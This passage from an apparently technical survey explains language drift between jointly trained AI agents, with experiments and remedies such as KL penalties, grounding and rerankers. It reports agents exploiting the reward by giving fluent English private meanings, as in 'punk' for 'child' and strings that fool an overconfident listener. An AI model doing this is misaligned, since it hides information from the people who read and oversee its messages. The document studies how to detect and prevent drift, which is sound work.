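In the fixed-order language, the agents kept the order and increasingly dropped the redundant marker. Seventeen of the 20 pairs ended up with shorter sentences, as had 14 of the 20 people. In the flexible language, the pairs got better at describing events they had not trained on, and their success rose from 38.7 to 61.5 per cent. They did this mostly by favouring one order. At the peak, object-first sentences were twice as common as subject-first ones. The pairs also kept the marker more often with one order than with the other,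 as people had done. Pairs that used fewer words were generally more ambiguous, and no pair became both wordier and more ambiguous.

The agents matched people only partly. Most people who learned the flexible language kept both orders and used the marker more systematically, while the agents let the marker fall from 67 to about 55 per cent. Several people were both brief and clear, but only one pair of agents was, by putting the subject first in 76 per cent of sentences and saving most markers for the rest. Lian and colleagues explain the lost markers in the fixed-order language as a tendency to make a language more systematic where this does no harm. This explains why the agents abandoned random marking, but not why nearly all pairs dropped the marker instead of always using it, which would have been just as systematic. Most pairs also saw their language collapse late in training, which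 Lian and colleagues attribute to the noise in REINFORCE. The human-like stage was therefore temporary, and someone who trained the agents for longer might have concluded that they only destroyed their language.

So the objection is partly right, because a shared reward can push a language towards patterns found in human languages and can make an ambiguous language clearer. But the agents changing the language benefit first. A listener that has learned that objects now usually come first can guess the meaning of an unmarked sentence better than chance, while a reader who still expects both orders equally often cannot. A sensible change can therefore mislead people reading the messages as much as a senseless one if nobody has told them about it.

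Word meanings also change in human languages, but slowly enough for readers to keep up. In linguistics, "semantic drift" covers words that become more general or more specific, and names of parts that come to stand for wholes. Jacob and colleagues cite research finding that the meanings of human words change remarkably slowly compared with the tasks people use them for. Other studies they cite link larger populations and more frequent use to a lower rate of word loss. These studies concern whether words survive rather than whether they keep their meaning, but they suggest that two agents practising a single task alone lack other speakers who would misunderstand a new usage, and other occasions on which the old meaning is still needed.

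## Testing whether messages still mean what they say

A language model can detect when a speaker's grammar has deteriorated, but not when the speaker and listener have settled on a private meaning for a correct English sentence. A human reader may notice the private meaning only when acting on the sentence leads to a mistake. A test for drift therefore needs several measures. The clip-art experiment of Lazaridou and colleagues is a good example because it scored 14 speakers in several ways on the same game. The speakers ranged from programs that repeated human captions to agents that invented a code from scratch.

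### The image game and its listeners

The pictures come from Abstract Scenes, a set of 10,000 synthetic scenes in which characters such as Mike and Jenny sit by fires, wear hats and run into bears. Each picture has about six captions. The listener chooses between the target and one distractor, so guessing succeeds half the time. The researchers kept a tenth of the pictures for testing and made 1,000 easy pairs from them, plus 1,000 difficult pairs in which the two pictures look alike. The speakers differed much less on the easy pairs, so the figures below are for the difficult ones.

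The speakers played with three kinds of listener. A joint listener trained together with its speaker. A fixed listener learned from human captions and then stayed unchanged. For each target, it trained on the caption that shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions. Human listeners gave 400 judgements per speaker. People who read many messages from one speaker may learn its habits and no longer judge as outsiders would, so the researchers mixed messages from several similar speakers in each session.

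They also tested how well people could pick the right picture from human captions, with 50 rounds per condition. People were right 81 per cent of the time when they read a randomly chosen caption of the target, and 97 per cent when another person had seen both pictures and chosen the most helpful caption. A speaker with perfect English but no knowledge of the task should therefore score about 81 per cent with people.

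### Grammar, word meaning and private meaning

The table shows six of the speakers. The gap is the joint listener's success rate minus the human listeners', in percentage points. The KL penalty in the third row discourages the speaker from moving its word probabilities away from those of the original captioning network.

| Speaker | Log probability | Log probability given the picture | Word overlap with captions | Three-word overlap | Joint listener | People | Gap |
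|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner, no training on the game | −8.63 | −7.72 | 73% | 30% | 77% | 78% | −1 |
| Captioner trained on the reward alone | −442.00 | −279.55 | 33% | 0% | 82% | 62% | +20 |
| The same with a KL penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 | 70% | 22% | 79% | 69% | +10 |
| Reward mixed with a little captioning | −18.08 | −19.67 | 78% | 18% | 94% | 71% | +23 |
| Chooser among a frozen captioner's sentences | −8.95 | −7.94 | 78% | 30% | 91% | 78% | +13 |
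| Invented code | – | – | – | – | 98% | 50% | +48 |

Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. To measure it, the researchers computed the log probability of each message under a language model that had no access to the pictures. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. If the logarithms are natural, the plain captioner's −8.63 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 5,600, and the speaker with the KL penalty wrote messages about 23 times less probable. Training on the reward alone lowered the score to −442 and produced messages such as "it is camping camping".

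Long messages get worse scores even when they are fluent, because the score is the sum of the words' log probabilities. If every word has a probability of one half, a ten-word message scores −6.9 and a twenty-word message −13.9. Testers should therefore divide the score by the number of words, especially if the agents pad their messages. They should also read a sample, since a language model may assign high probability to endless repetition. The test does not detect messages that are fluent but false.

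Semantic drift occurs when a message's literal meaning no longer fits what it describes, as when a speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground. One measure is again a log probability, but from a model that also takes the target picture as input. The other is the message's overlap with the human captions, counted in either single words (excluding function words) or three-word sequences.

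Each of these measures can mislead. The speaker trained on reward plus a little captioning wrote "mike is jenny on the the tent", yet it scored higher than the plain captioner on single-word overlap, because that measure ignores word order. The three-word measure shows the damage. Overlap also penalises true descriptions that aren't in the reference captions. The picture-based log probability favours speakers that choose among sentences from a similar captioning model, since those sentences are already likely under such a model. If the captioning model has a word wrong, the speaker can repeat the mistake and the test can miss it.

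The researchers checked which measures tracked human understanding by comparing the scores of messages that people interpreted correctly with the scores of those they got wrong. Single-word overlap separated the two groups for six of nine speakers, plain log probability for three, and picture-based log probability, which was meant to capture meaning, for none. Single-word overlap was therefore the more useful of the two semantic measures here, but it requires human descriptions of the same thing the message describes.

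When messages are orders, testers can compare them with what the listener does. In the strategy game of Jacob and colleagues, this means tabulating the unit that the speaker ordered against the unit that the listener built. Every entry where the two differ is a departure from English, although the table can't show which agent started it. (Where the message translates a known sentence, a score against a human translation does a similar job.)

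In pragmatic drift, the sentence stays fluent and true, but the listener reads it differently from how a human would. Lazaridou and colleagues estimated this drift with the gap in the last column. The invented code is the extreme case, since its own listener succeeds 98 per cent of the time and people do no better than chance, but its grammar and word meanings have gone too. The chooser in the fifth row is more worrying. Its language scores are about as good as the plain captioner's and people understand it equally well, but its partner does 14 points better than the captioner's partner, so training on the game helped only the partner.

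Testers should compare the gap between the trained listener's score and people's with the gap for human-written messages, rather than with zero. When the speaker repeated random human captions, the listener trained on them scored 74 per cent and people scored 81, a gap of −7. With captions chosen to set the target apart, the gap was −14. Because trained listeners were worse than people at reading plain English, a speaker whose gap is zero may already be passing some private information that makes up the difference.

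A gap between the trained listener's accuracy and people's also doesn't show that the agents have given words private meanings. The listener may notice a small difference between two pictures that people overlook, and the message may describe that difference in ordinary English. The only way to tell is to read the messages from rounds in which the listener succeeded and people failed.

Human judgements are expensive, and the fixed listener was a fairly good substitute. Across the 13 speakers tested with all three kinds of listener, its success rate differed from people's by about 4 points on average, compared with 11 for the joint listener. However, its success rate was 8 points higher than people's for the speaker with the KL penalty. It also no longer provides an independent test once a speaker has trained against it.

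### True captions that mislead

Drift is hardest to detect in the earlier experiment, where the speaker could only choose among human captions of the target. Every message is a human caption, so overlap with the captions is complete and the language model's scores show no problem. Only the gap changed, growing as more of the two networks was trained on the reward.

Sampling error limits how precisely these differences can be measured. The standard error of a success rate p over n judgements is √(p(1 − p)/n). When the reward could change only the choice of caption, people succeeded 92 per cent of the time, which has a standard error of 1.4 points with 400 judgements. If the joint listener played all 1,000 difficult pairs, its 88 per cent has a standard error of 1.0 points. The standard error of the 4-point gap is then √(1.4² + 1.0²), or 1.7 points, and its 95 per cent interval extends about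 3.3 points either side.

| What the reward could change | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of caption | −4 | −7 to −1 |
| Also the speaker's vision | +2 | −1 to +5 |
| Also the listener's vision | +8 | +5 to +11 |

The total change of 12 points is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in which rounds were sampled. Each 6-point step is about two and a half standard errors, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence. The fall in people's own success, from 92 to 88 per cent, is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance. A tester would need about 880 judgements per speaker to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real drop of that size.

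Eight of the 12 points came from the partner doing better and only four from people doing worse. The data therefore strongly support the claim that the trained pair exchanged information that people could not get from the same sentences, but only weakly support the claim that the chosen captions became worse for people. The intervals leave out variation between training runs, which could be larger than the sampling error. Accounting for repeated judgements by the same person would widen them further.

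A more direct test than the average gap uses only the rounds in which the message is true of both pictures, as "Mike has a hat" was. A tester could ask people to mark these rounds, then compare the trained listener with human listeners on them. If people guess right in 50 of 100 such rounds, the standard error is 5, so a trained listener that is right in 80 has clearly learned something that the English doesn't contain. To find out what, the tester could give it "Mike has a hat" with many pairs in which Mike wears a hat in both pictures. If it keeps picking the yellow hat, or the darker picture, that is the sentence's private meaning.

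### Games with people

A single choice between two pictures is a narrow test of communication. In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) used a longer exchange, in which people questioned an agent about a photograph only the agent could see. Each person read a short machine-written caption of the photograph, asked nine questions, and then guessed from a pool of similar photographs until they found the right one.

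One version of the agent had trained only by imitating human dialogues. The other had started the same way, then trained by reinforcement learning with a questioning bot. In earlier work on a pool of about 10,000 images, this joint training had moved the correct image from roughly 1,000th to 500th place in the questioning bot's ranking. When people took the questioning bot's place, the joint training made no detectable difference. Over 560 games, they needed 6.86 guesses on average with the imitation-only version and 7.19 with the reinforcement-trained version (p = 0.44). They also rated the two about equally for accuracy, fluency and four other qualities.

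It is tempting to read this as evidence of drift in the answers, but the bots' own results point elsewhere:

| Who asked the questions | Guesses with the imitating answerer | Guesses with the reinforcement-trained answerer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Imitating bot | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Reinforcement-trained bot | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Replacing the answerer barely helped the bots either. Most of their gain came from the questioner, the role people took in the experiment. The experiment shows that a better score for two bots need not carry over to a team with a person in it, but it doesn't show that reinforcement changed the meaning of the answers. To test that, people would have to answer the reinforcement-trained bot's questions, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues left to future work.

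The results do rule out a large benefit. The two 95 per cent intervals combined put the reinforcement-trained answerer between 0.4 guesses better and 1.1 guesses worse for people, a range that excludes the bots' improvement from 5.6 to 4.7. But only 28 people tested each version, playing ten games each, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. The researchers limited each person to ten games because people get better at predicting an agent as they become familiar with it.

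### Swapping partners between training runs

An easier test, called cross-play, pairs a speaker from one training run with a listener from another. *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020) describes this listener as one that the speaker has neither met nor influenced. If two agents trained together do well with each other but fail with agents from other runs, they have conventions of their own.

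Scores can drop sharply when agents play with partners they didn't train with. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colour or number. One kind of agent averaged 23.97 out of 25 with its training partner and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. One agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Hanabi hints give true information about the cards, so this resembles the private reading of Mike's hat, although these agents had no human language to drift from.

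*Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026) ran a similar test on agents that describe pictures of handwritten digits by sketching them for each other. With ten candidates, guessing succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Agents that had trained only with themselves reached 95 per cent on their own sketches and 23 per cent on those of strangers. Kim scores the two directions separately, because A's listener may understand B's speaker even if B's listener doesn't understand A's. With agents that started in English, comparing the two scores can help to locate a change. If one run's listener understands every speaker but no other run's listener understands its speaker, the problem is probably in the speaker.

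Failure in a partner swap is good evidence of private conventions, but success is weaker evidence that people can read the messages. In Kim's experiment, agents trained in groups of 256 reached 90 per cent with agents they had not trained with, yet their sketches still looked highly abstract to people. Hu and colleagues found the same problem in games with 20 people from a board game club. One bot averaged 20.99 with agents trained the same way from a different random seed, but 9.15 with people, and 85 per cent of its games with people ended early after too many mistakes. Another bot, trained to cope with unfamiliar partners, averaged 15.75 with people.

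Separate runs can also drift in the same direction. In the two-button game, a listener that starts at 0.6 ends up with reversed English in 40 per cent of runs if the speaker's starting value is random. Two independent runs both keep English 36 per cent of the time and both reverse it 16 per cent of the time. In the remaining 48 per cent they disagree, and the swap reveals the drift. About 31 per cent of successful swaps (16 in 52) therefore pair two agents that both use English backwards. If the game's rules favour a misreading, as they may have with "swordman" and "spearman", drifted runs would agree even more often. The remedy is to include at least one listener whose English comes from human data alone.

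How much a swap shows can depend on how the partners were trained. Developers will usually have runs that differ only in their random seeds, while partners in the real world may come from other teams. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether swapping partners between seeds is enough. They trained 176 agent teams with 22 versions of the code, discarded the 11 versions that played poorly, and compared swaps within a version to swaps between versions. The average scores were almost the same, at 4.89 and 4.85. But they tested only one game and one training method, and that method was designed for play with unfamiliar partners. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, a 2023 paper on learned messages, reports particularly bad results when the partners were trained with different methods.

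Wolski and colleagues found that swap scores fall into clusters, so two or three runs may all land in the same one. Using every possible pair makes the result look more certain than it is. Eight runs form 28 pairs, but at most four of those pairs can be chosen without using a run twice. If three of the eight runs are weak, 18 of the 28 pairs include at least one of them. Wolski and colleagues therefore let each run appear in only one pair when they calculated confidence intervals.

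### Whether the listener uses the messages

All these tests assume that the messages influence what the listener does. In a referential game, the listener can't beat chance without them. In a richer task, it may act on its own observations and ignore the speaker, and then the team's success isn't evidence about the messages.

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. Positive signalling means that a message depends on what its sender sees or does. Positive listening means that a message changes what the receiver does. An agent can show positive signalling even if its messages don't affect what its partner does.

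They showed this with two agents that played a game with random payoffs. Both agents saw the payoffs, exchanged one-symbol messages and then chose an action. The messages predicted the sender's next action, so the sender seemed to be announcing its move. On a measure of that link, the agents scored 0.202 in the smallest game, compared with 0.001 for random messages. The researchers then trained new agents and replaced every message with a random symbol before it reached the other agent. The new agents still scored 0.198, although their messages could not have been of any use.

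The link arose because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its message and its action. Those layers grouped situations by the action that suited them, so the symbols followed the same grouping by accident. When the researchers gave messages a separate network, the link almost disappeared, falling to 0.028. Many systems share layers in this way, and a language model that uses one set of weights to write messages and choose actions shares nearly all its layers between the two tasks.

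To test whether an agent is listening, the tester has to change the message and observe what the agent does. Lowe and colleagues propose a measure for this called the causal influence of communication. For one situation at a time, the tester gives the listener each possible message and records the probabilities of its actions. The score is the mutual information between message and action, which is zero if the message doesn't change those probabilities.

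In the two-button game, suppose a listener pushes red with probability 0.9 after "push red" and 0.2 after "push blue", and both messages are equally common. It then pushes red 55 per cent of the time overall, and the score is

½[0.9 ln(0.9/0.55) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45)] + ½[0.2 ln(0.2/0.55) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.45)] ≈ 0.28

The maximum for two messages is ln 2, about 0.69. In the payoff experiment, the reported scores have a nonzero minimum and hardly rose above it. Scores were within 2 per cent of that minimum in 89 per cent of rounds in the smallest game and 99.9 per cent in the largest.

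A test of whether a word affects the listener's action should hold the situation fixed. A listener that clicks on the dog after reading "dog" will click left in half of the rounds and right in the other half, depending on where the dog is. Averaged over all rounds, the word is unrelated to which side the listener clicks, even though the listener depends on it completely.

Replacing messages with ones from other rounds is a better test than switching them off after training. Networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, so a listener trained with symbols may break down when it receives only zeros, even if the symbols never carried useful information. Messages from other rounds avoid this problem because the listener has seen similar ones. Lowe and colleagues also suggest training a second team without a channel from the start and comparing rewards. If the team with the channel earns more, it is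 using the channel, but equal rewards don't prove that it isn't.

Under the definition above, an agent listens if a single message changes its behaviour. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this a relatively weak demand and adds a version that accounts for how sensitive the listener is. Someone checking for drift could also replace each message with a human paraphrase. If the listener acts differently on "Mike is wearing a hat" than on "Mike has a hat", it is responding to something other than the English meaning.

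### An order for the tests

Before joint training starts, the tester has to save copies of the speaker and the listener, and record how well people and the saved listener do with human-written messages on the same rounds. The tests that take little effort can run throughout training. Games with people can wait until those tests find no problems or a decision depends on the result. The findings apply only to the version tested, so the agents need testing again after further joint training.

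| Step | Test | What a bad result warrants | What a good result warrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap in messages from other rounds and see whether the listener acts differently | The messages don't explain the listener's actions, however readable they are | The messages matter, but their meaning is still open |
| 2 | Compute log probability per word under a language model from outside the training run, and read a sample | Grammar has decayed, or the style is unusual | The text looks like English and may still be false |
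| 3 | Compare messages with human descriptions, or orders with actions | Words have probably shifted, unless the descriptions were incomplete | The messages are literally accurate as far as the descriptions go |
| 4 | Replace the trained listener with the saved one | The team relies on something the saved listener never learned, either a private meaning or a better skill | Ordinary English still carries most of the information |
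| 5 | Swap speakers and listeners between several runs, in both directions | Pairs have conventions of their own | The runs share conventions, which may or may not be English |
| 6 | Have new people act on the messages, with at least 400 judgements per speaker | If people trail the trained listener by more than they do with human-written messages, pragmatic drift is likely | People can rely on the messages for this task, within the margin of error |

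## Tying the speaker to pretrained language

Tests can detect drift in a protocol only after it has happened. Designers can also try to limit drift during training by tying the speaker to a model pretrained on human text. Some methods add a reward term that penalizes the speaker for moving away from that model. Others keep the pretrained model fixed and use the reward to adjust something else.

### French to English to German

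Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game in which drift is unusually easy to measure. The speaker reads a French sentence and writes an English one. The listener reads only the English and writes German. The pair does well if the German is right, even if the English has drifted.

Both agents first learned to translate from transcripts of TED talks, so their messages began as English. They then trained together on about 30,000 photographs, each with a caption in French, English and German. The speaker learned by REINFORCE, with the reward

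R = log p_B(German | English message)

where p_B is the probability that the listener gives to the correct German caption. The listener learned by ordinary supervised training on the correct German, so it could adapt to any change in the speaker's English. Neither agent saw the human English captions, which the researchers kept for measuring drift.

They scored both languages with BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one. For each sequence length from one to four words, BLEU calculates the share of the translation's sequences that also appear in the human version. It then multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the score if the translation is too short. If the human caption is "a child sitting on a rock formation" and the agent writes "a punk sitting on a rock formation", the shares are 6/7, 4/6, 3/5 and 2/4, which gives a BLEU of 64 out of 100. "A toddler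 sitting on a rock formation" also scores 64, because BLEU counts matches and doesn't measure how wrong a mismatch is. It works better as an average over many sentences than as a score for a single sentence.

The speaker had no incentive to finish its messages and tended to repeat the same word, which would have lowered BLEU through length alone. Lee and colleagues therefore capped each English message at the length of the French sentence. Scores below are averages over three runs where both agents trained:

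| Training on the captions | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Listener only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, task reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With an image term | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With a language-model term (general text) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With a language-model term (photo captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| With general text and images | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| With photo captions and images | 26.24 | 27.86 |

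Joint training on the task reward alone raised the German score by 8 points and cut the English score by more than half. About three quarters of the German gain came from the listener's own learning, since the German score reached 22.37 with the speaker frozen. Training the speaker as well added about 2 points to the German score and lowered the English score by 15.

### Paying for fluent English

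To protect the English, Lee and colleagues added the score of a language model trained on ordinary English text:

R = log p_B(German | English message) + β_LM log p_LM(English message)

The weight β_LM sets how much fluency matters relative to the task. A message full of repeated words has a low probability under the language model, so the speaker loses reward for it. With this term, the English score recovered to between 21.63 and 25.05, depending on the language model's training text. Models trained on photo captions did best, while one trained on both captions and general text scored 23.60, so the kind of text mattered more here than the amount.

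The German score rose too, from 24.51 to as much as 27.67. This is surprising, because a speaker without the constraint could have found the same messages. One likely reason is that REINFORCE searches badly among sentences built from 20,000 possible word pieces, and the language model steers it towards sentences the listener can already read. Whether constraining language must ultimately reduce reward is a separate dispute, which has become more pressing with large language models.

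Agents trained with the language model's fluency term used common words too often, whereas agents trained on the task reward alone used them too rarely. The agents with the fluency term also favoured quotation marks, which are frequent in general text but rare in captions. One message about an old man in a black jacket left out the colour and ended with stray quotation marks.

### "Punk" for "child"

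One model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 development captions where the human-written English contained "child". Nothing in its training data connected the two words. For a child sitting on a rock, the speaker wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the listener correctly wrote "Kind", the German for "child". Lee and colleagues saw such swaps in agents trained on the task reward alone and, less often, in agents also trained with the language-model term.

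A language model would have penalized the printed "punk" messages for their repetitions rather than for the word "punk". "A punk sitting on a rock" is good English, and a model without access to the French or the photograph has little basis for scoring "child" higher.

An invented example shows how the reward can favour the swap. Suppose the listener gives "Kind" a probability of 0.9 after reading "punk" and 0.6 after "child". Using "punk" then raises the task reward by ln(0.9/0.6), or 0.41. If the language model gives "punk" a tenth of the probability of "child" at that point in the sentence, and β_LM is 0.1, the language-model term falls by 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23. The speaker's total reward is therefore 0.18 higher with "punk".

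Lee and colleagues' second remedy was to ground the message in the photograph:

R = log p_B(German | English message) + β_G log p_G(image | English message)

Here p_G comes from a separate model, trained on captioned photographs to match captions with pictures. In the example, suppose this model assigns the photograph of the child a probability twenty times lower after "punk" than after "child". With β_G also at 0.1, the speaker loses a further 0.1 × ln 20, or 0.30, by saying "punk". The two penalties add up to 0.53, more than the 0.41 it gains, so "child" scores higher.

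In the experiment, agents with both terms reached between 23.65 and 26.24 for English, and the researchers found no swaps like "punk" among them. The image term did little by itself, probably because a jumbled message can still pick out the right photograph. How often the speaker used the same word as a human translator shows what each term contributed:

| Speaker's reward | "to" | Articles and similar words | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives |
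|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 22% | 57% | 38% | 17% | 32% |
| With the language-model term | 55% | 72% | 39% | 18% | 21% |
| With language-model and image terms | 62% | 74% | 43% | 26% | 33% |

The language-model term restored function words, hardly changed the recovery of nouns and verbs, and worsened that of adjectives. Grounding recovered some content words, though human readers would still find many of them changed.

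The gain from grounding is modest compared with the differences between runs. Adding the image term to a language-model term raised English BLEU by 1.1 to 2.0 points, while the standard deviation across three runs was as high as 1.9. The significance test compared sentences from one run of each kind, so it doesn't show how another run would turn out. More convincing evidence is that the image term raised the English score in all five comparisons, including the one without a language model.

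An image term can only protect words for things that photographs show, which excludes promises, prices and plans. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* proposes testing words against other shared events. Agents judge the same events, keep the terms on which they rarely disagree, and reason only with those. This cut disagreement by 72 to 96 per cent in simulations and by 51 per cent between fine-tuned language models. But the method only certifies that agents agree with each other, so two agents that both call children "punks" would pass. To catch such errors, at least one party to the test has to get its meanings from people.

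### Penalising distance from the starting model

Another common tie is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The trainer keeps a reference copy of the model and subtracts a charge for moving away from it. In the notation of *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024), simplified to one situation, the speaker maximises

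J = Σ π(m) r(m) − β Σ π(m) log [π(m) / π₀(m)]

where π(m) is the speaker's probability of sending message m, π₀(m) is the reference model's, and r(m) is the reward. The speaker that does best has the probabilities

π(m) ∝ π₀(m) exp(r(m)/β)

Training multiplies each message's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. When β is large, the factors are all close to 1 and the speaker hardly changes, but when β is small, the speaker's choice of message depends almost entirely on reward.

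Take the same listener as before, which gives "Kind" a probability of 0.6 after "child" and 0.9 after "punk", and use the logarithms of these probabilities as rewards. Suppose the pretrained speaker writes "child" 99 per cent of the time and "punk" 1 per cent. The reward multiplies the odds of "punk" by 1.5 to the power 1/β:

| β | Speaker writes "punk" | Listener's average probability of "Kind" |
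|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 7% | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 97% | 0.89 |

As β falls from 0.2 to 0.05, "punk" goes from an occasional slip to the speaker's normal word for a child. The designer can't find a safe β in advance, because it depends on how much using "punk" helps the listener. If joint training later makes the listener more confident in interpreting "punk", a β that was high enough at the start may become too low.

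*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes a way to tighten the tie after training, by blending the trained model's scores with the reference's at each word. This has the effect of a larger β. In the example, an equal blend of the reference and the speaker trained at β = 0.05 behaves like a speaker trained at 0.1, giving "punk" a probability of 37 per cent. The match is only approximate for whole sentences built word by word. If the listener also changed during training, it may do badly with the more English-like messages it now receives.

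The penalty also doesn't depend on whether a change is good. If the reference uses "kid" as rarely as "punk", switching to either word brings the same penalty. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found something similar in language models after supervised fine-tuning. A larger KL coefficient generally reduced unwanted changes in their behaviour, but it pulled them back towards the starting model whether a change was harmful or beneficial.

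The choice of reference model matters a good deal. The divergence has two parts:

KL = Σ π(m) log π(m) − Σ π(m) log π₀(m)

Lowering the first part of the KL penalty favours variety in the speaker's messages. The second part is Lee and colleagues' language-model term, and lowering it favours messages that are probable under the reference. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), which proposes training in generations instead, tested the KL penalty on the same translation game, using a language model trained on captions as the reference. Task and language scores were both worse than with no penalty, which the paper attributes mainly to the pressure for variety. Without that pressure, both scores were better than with no penalty, although the language still drifted more than it did with training in generations.

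The reference in that test could score how much a sentence resembled a typical caption, but it had no access to the French sentence. A frozen copy of the speaker would be a better reference for most purposes. The penalty would then start at zero and affect the speaker only after the reward has changed it. Because the copy also receives the French sentence, it would give "punk" a low probability when the French word is "enfant". A general language model can't protect against that kind of mistranslation.

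Even the better kind of penalty may not be enough. In Lazaridou and colleagues' clip-art game, it fixed most of the speaker's grammar, but people still succeeded less often with this speaker (69 per cent) than with a captioner that had never trained on the game (78 per cent). The speaker's errors included "mike is sitting on the tent".

### Choosing among a frozen model's sentences

As an alternative, Lazaridou and colleagues froze the captioner and used the reward to train only a reranker, the chooser from the clip-art tests. The reranker picks one of 20 sentences that the captioner proposes. The captioner sees only the target picture, while the reranker also sees the distractor. The reward can therefore change which English sentence the speaker sends but not how the captioner builds sentences.

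They tried two scoring rules. The product-of-experts reranker multiplies two numbers for each sentence:

score(s) = q(s | both pictures, target) × p(s | target)^λ

The reward trains the first factor, q, which measures how well the sentence suits this particular pair of pictures. The second factor is the captioner's probability for the sentence, and λ is either 1 or 0. When λ is 0, the captioner proposes the 20 candidates but does not affect the choice among them.

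The noisy-channel reranker replaces q with a guess at what a listener would do:

score(s) = p(target | s, both pictures) × p(s | target)

Suppose both pictures show Mike in a hat, but only the target has a fire. The captioner gives "Mike has a hat" a probability of 0.40 and "Mike sits by a fire" 0.30. A listener would pick the target half the time after hearing about the hat and 95 per cent of the time after hearing about the fire. Multiplying the two probabilities for each sentence gives scores of 0.20 and 0.285, so the speaker mentions the fire. If the captioner proposed the false sentence "the tent is in the tree" with a probability of 0.01, that sentence's score could never exceed 0.01, even if the listener had learned to identify the target from it.

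The results on the harder pairs of pictures, as success rates, were:

| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner, never trained on the game | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 92% | 81% | 81% |
| Product of experts, λ = 1 | 91% | 83% | 78% |
| Noisy channel | 83% | 84% | 86% |

The noisy-channel speaker did worst of the three rerankers with its own partner and best with people. Among speakers that wrote their own sentences, its only statistically significant lead was over the captioner, at 8 points, or about three standard errors with 400 judgements each. It may have drifted less because its trained part has to estimate which picture a sentence fits, which leaves less room for private conventions with its partner than the free score in the product of experts does. That guess fits the difference between each speaker's score with its partner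 and its score with people, which was −3 points for the noisy channel and +11 and +13 for the other two.

The gap between 86 per cent for reranking and 69 for the KL speaker partly reflects what each method could see, not just how well it resisted drift. The rerankers could compare the two pictures, but the KL speaker never saw the distractor because its captioner accepted only one picture. It could learn at most to write more distinctive captions in general. A fairer comparison is with the captioner before fine-tuning, which also saw only one picture and still did 9 points better with people than the KL speaker.

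Reranking works only if the frozen model proposes something useful. If one in ten of its sentences is useful, a set of 20 contains at least one useful sentence 88 per cent of the time. This falls to 18 per cent if one in a hundred is useful, and to 2 per cent if one in a thousand is. A captioner trained on the same kind of picture can meet this condition. Lazaridou and colleagues expect poor results with a general language model such as GPT-2, because its sentences might be unrelated to the task.

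Giving the rerankers better sentences to choose from helps. When they chose among captions written by people, human listeners succeeded 93 per cent of the time with the product of experts and 88 per cent with the noisy channel. But the choice of sentence can itself become a signal, as it did with "Mike has a hat".

### A listener that does not learn

Private arrangements need two parties, so another remedy is to freeze the listener. Facebook's negotiation researchers did this in 2017, and Lazaridou and colleagues did it again with a listener trained on well-chosen human captions. They retrained four of their speakers against it:

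| Speaker | People, after training with a joint listener | People, after training with the fixed listener | Fixed listener's own success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with KL penalty | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Reward mixed with a little captioning | 71% | 68% | 80% |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 81% | 86% | 93% |
| Noisy channel | 86% | 87% | 88% |

Freezing the listener helped two speakers by 5 or 6 points, which is about two standard errors if the researchers again collected 400 judgements per speaker. It made little difference to the noisy channel. With all four speakers, the fixed listener did better than people, by as much as 12 points (last column). Part of each speaker's gain was therefore specific to the listener it trained with, even though that listener never changed.

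Wang, White and colleagues (2021) tested an extreme case of this weakness in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*. Their speaker described one of three pictures of coloured shapes to a frozen listener that had learned from correct descriptions. The listener's judgement was the speaker's only source of English. When limited to the 15 word pieces used in the shape descriptions, the speaker succeeded in 90 per cent of new games with its own listener and 80 per cent with a listener it had not trained with.

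Wang and colleagues then gave the speaker all 51,000 word pieces in GPT-2's vocabulary. It still succeeded 94 per cent of the time with the listener it had trained with, but 36 per cent of the time with a new one, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. Only 1 per cent of the word pieces it used related to shapes or colours.

They traced the failure to the listener's confidence. A person who reads gibberish doesn't know which picture it means, but the listener, a frozen network trained only on proper descriptions, gave nearly all its probability to one picture even when the string was unlike anything in its training data. The speaker learned which strings made the listener confident in the right picture. Given the same strings, other listeners were just as confident in different pictures.

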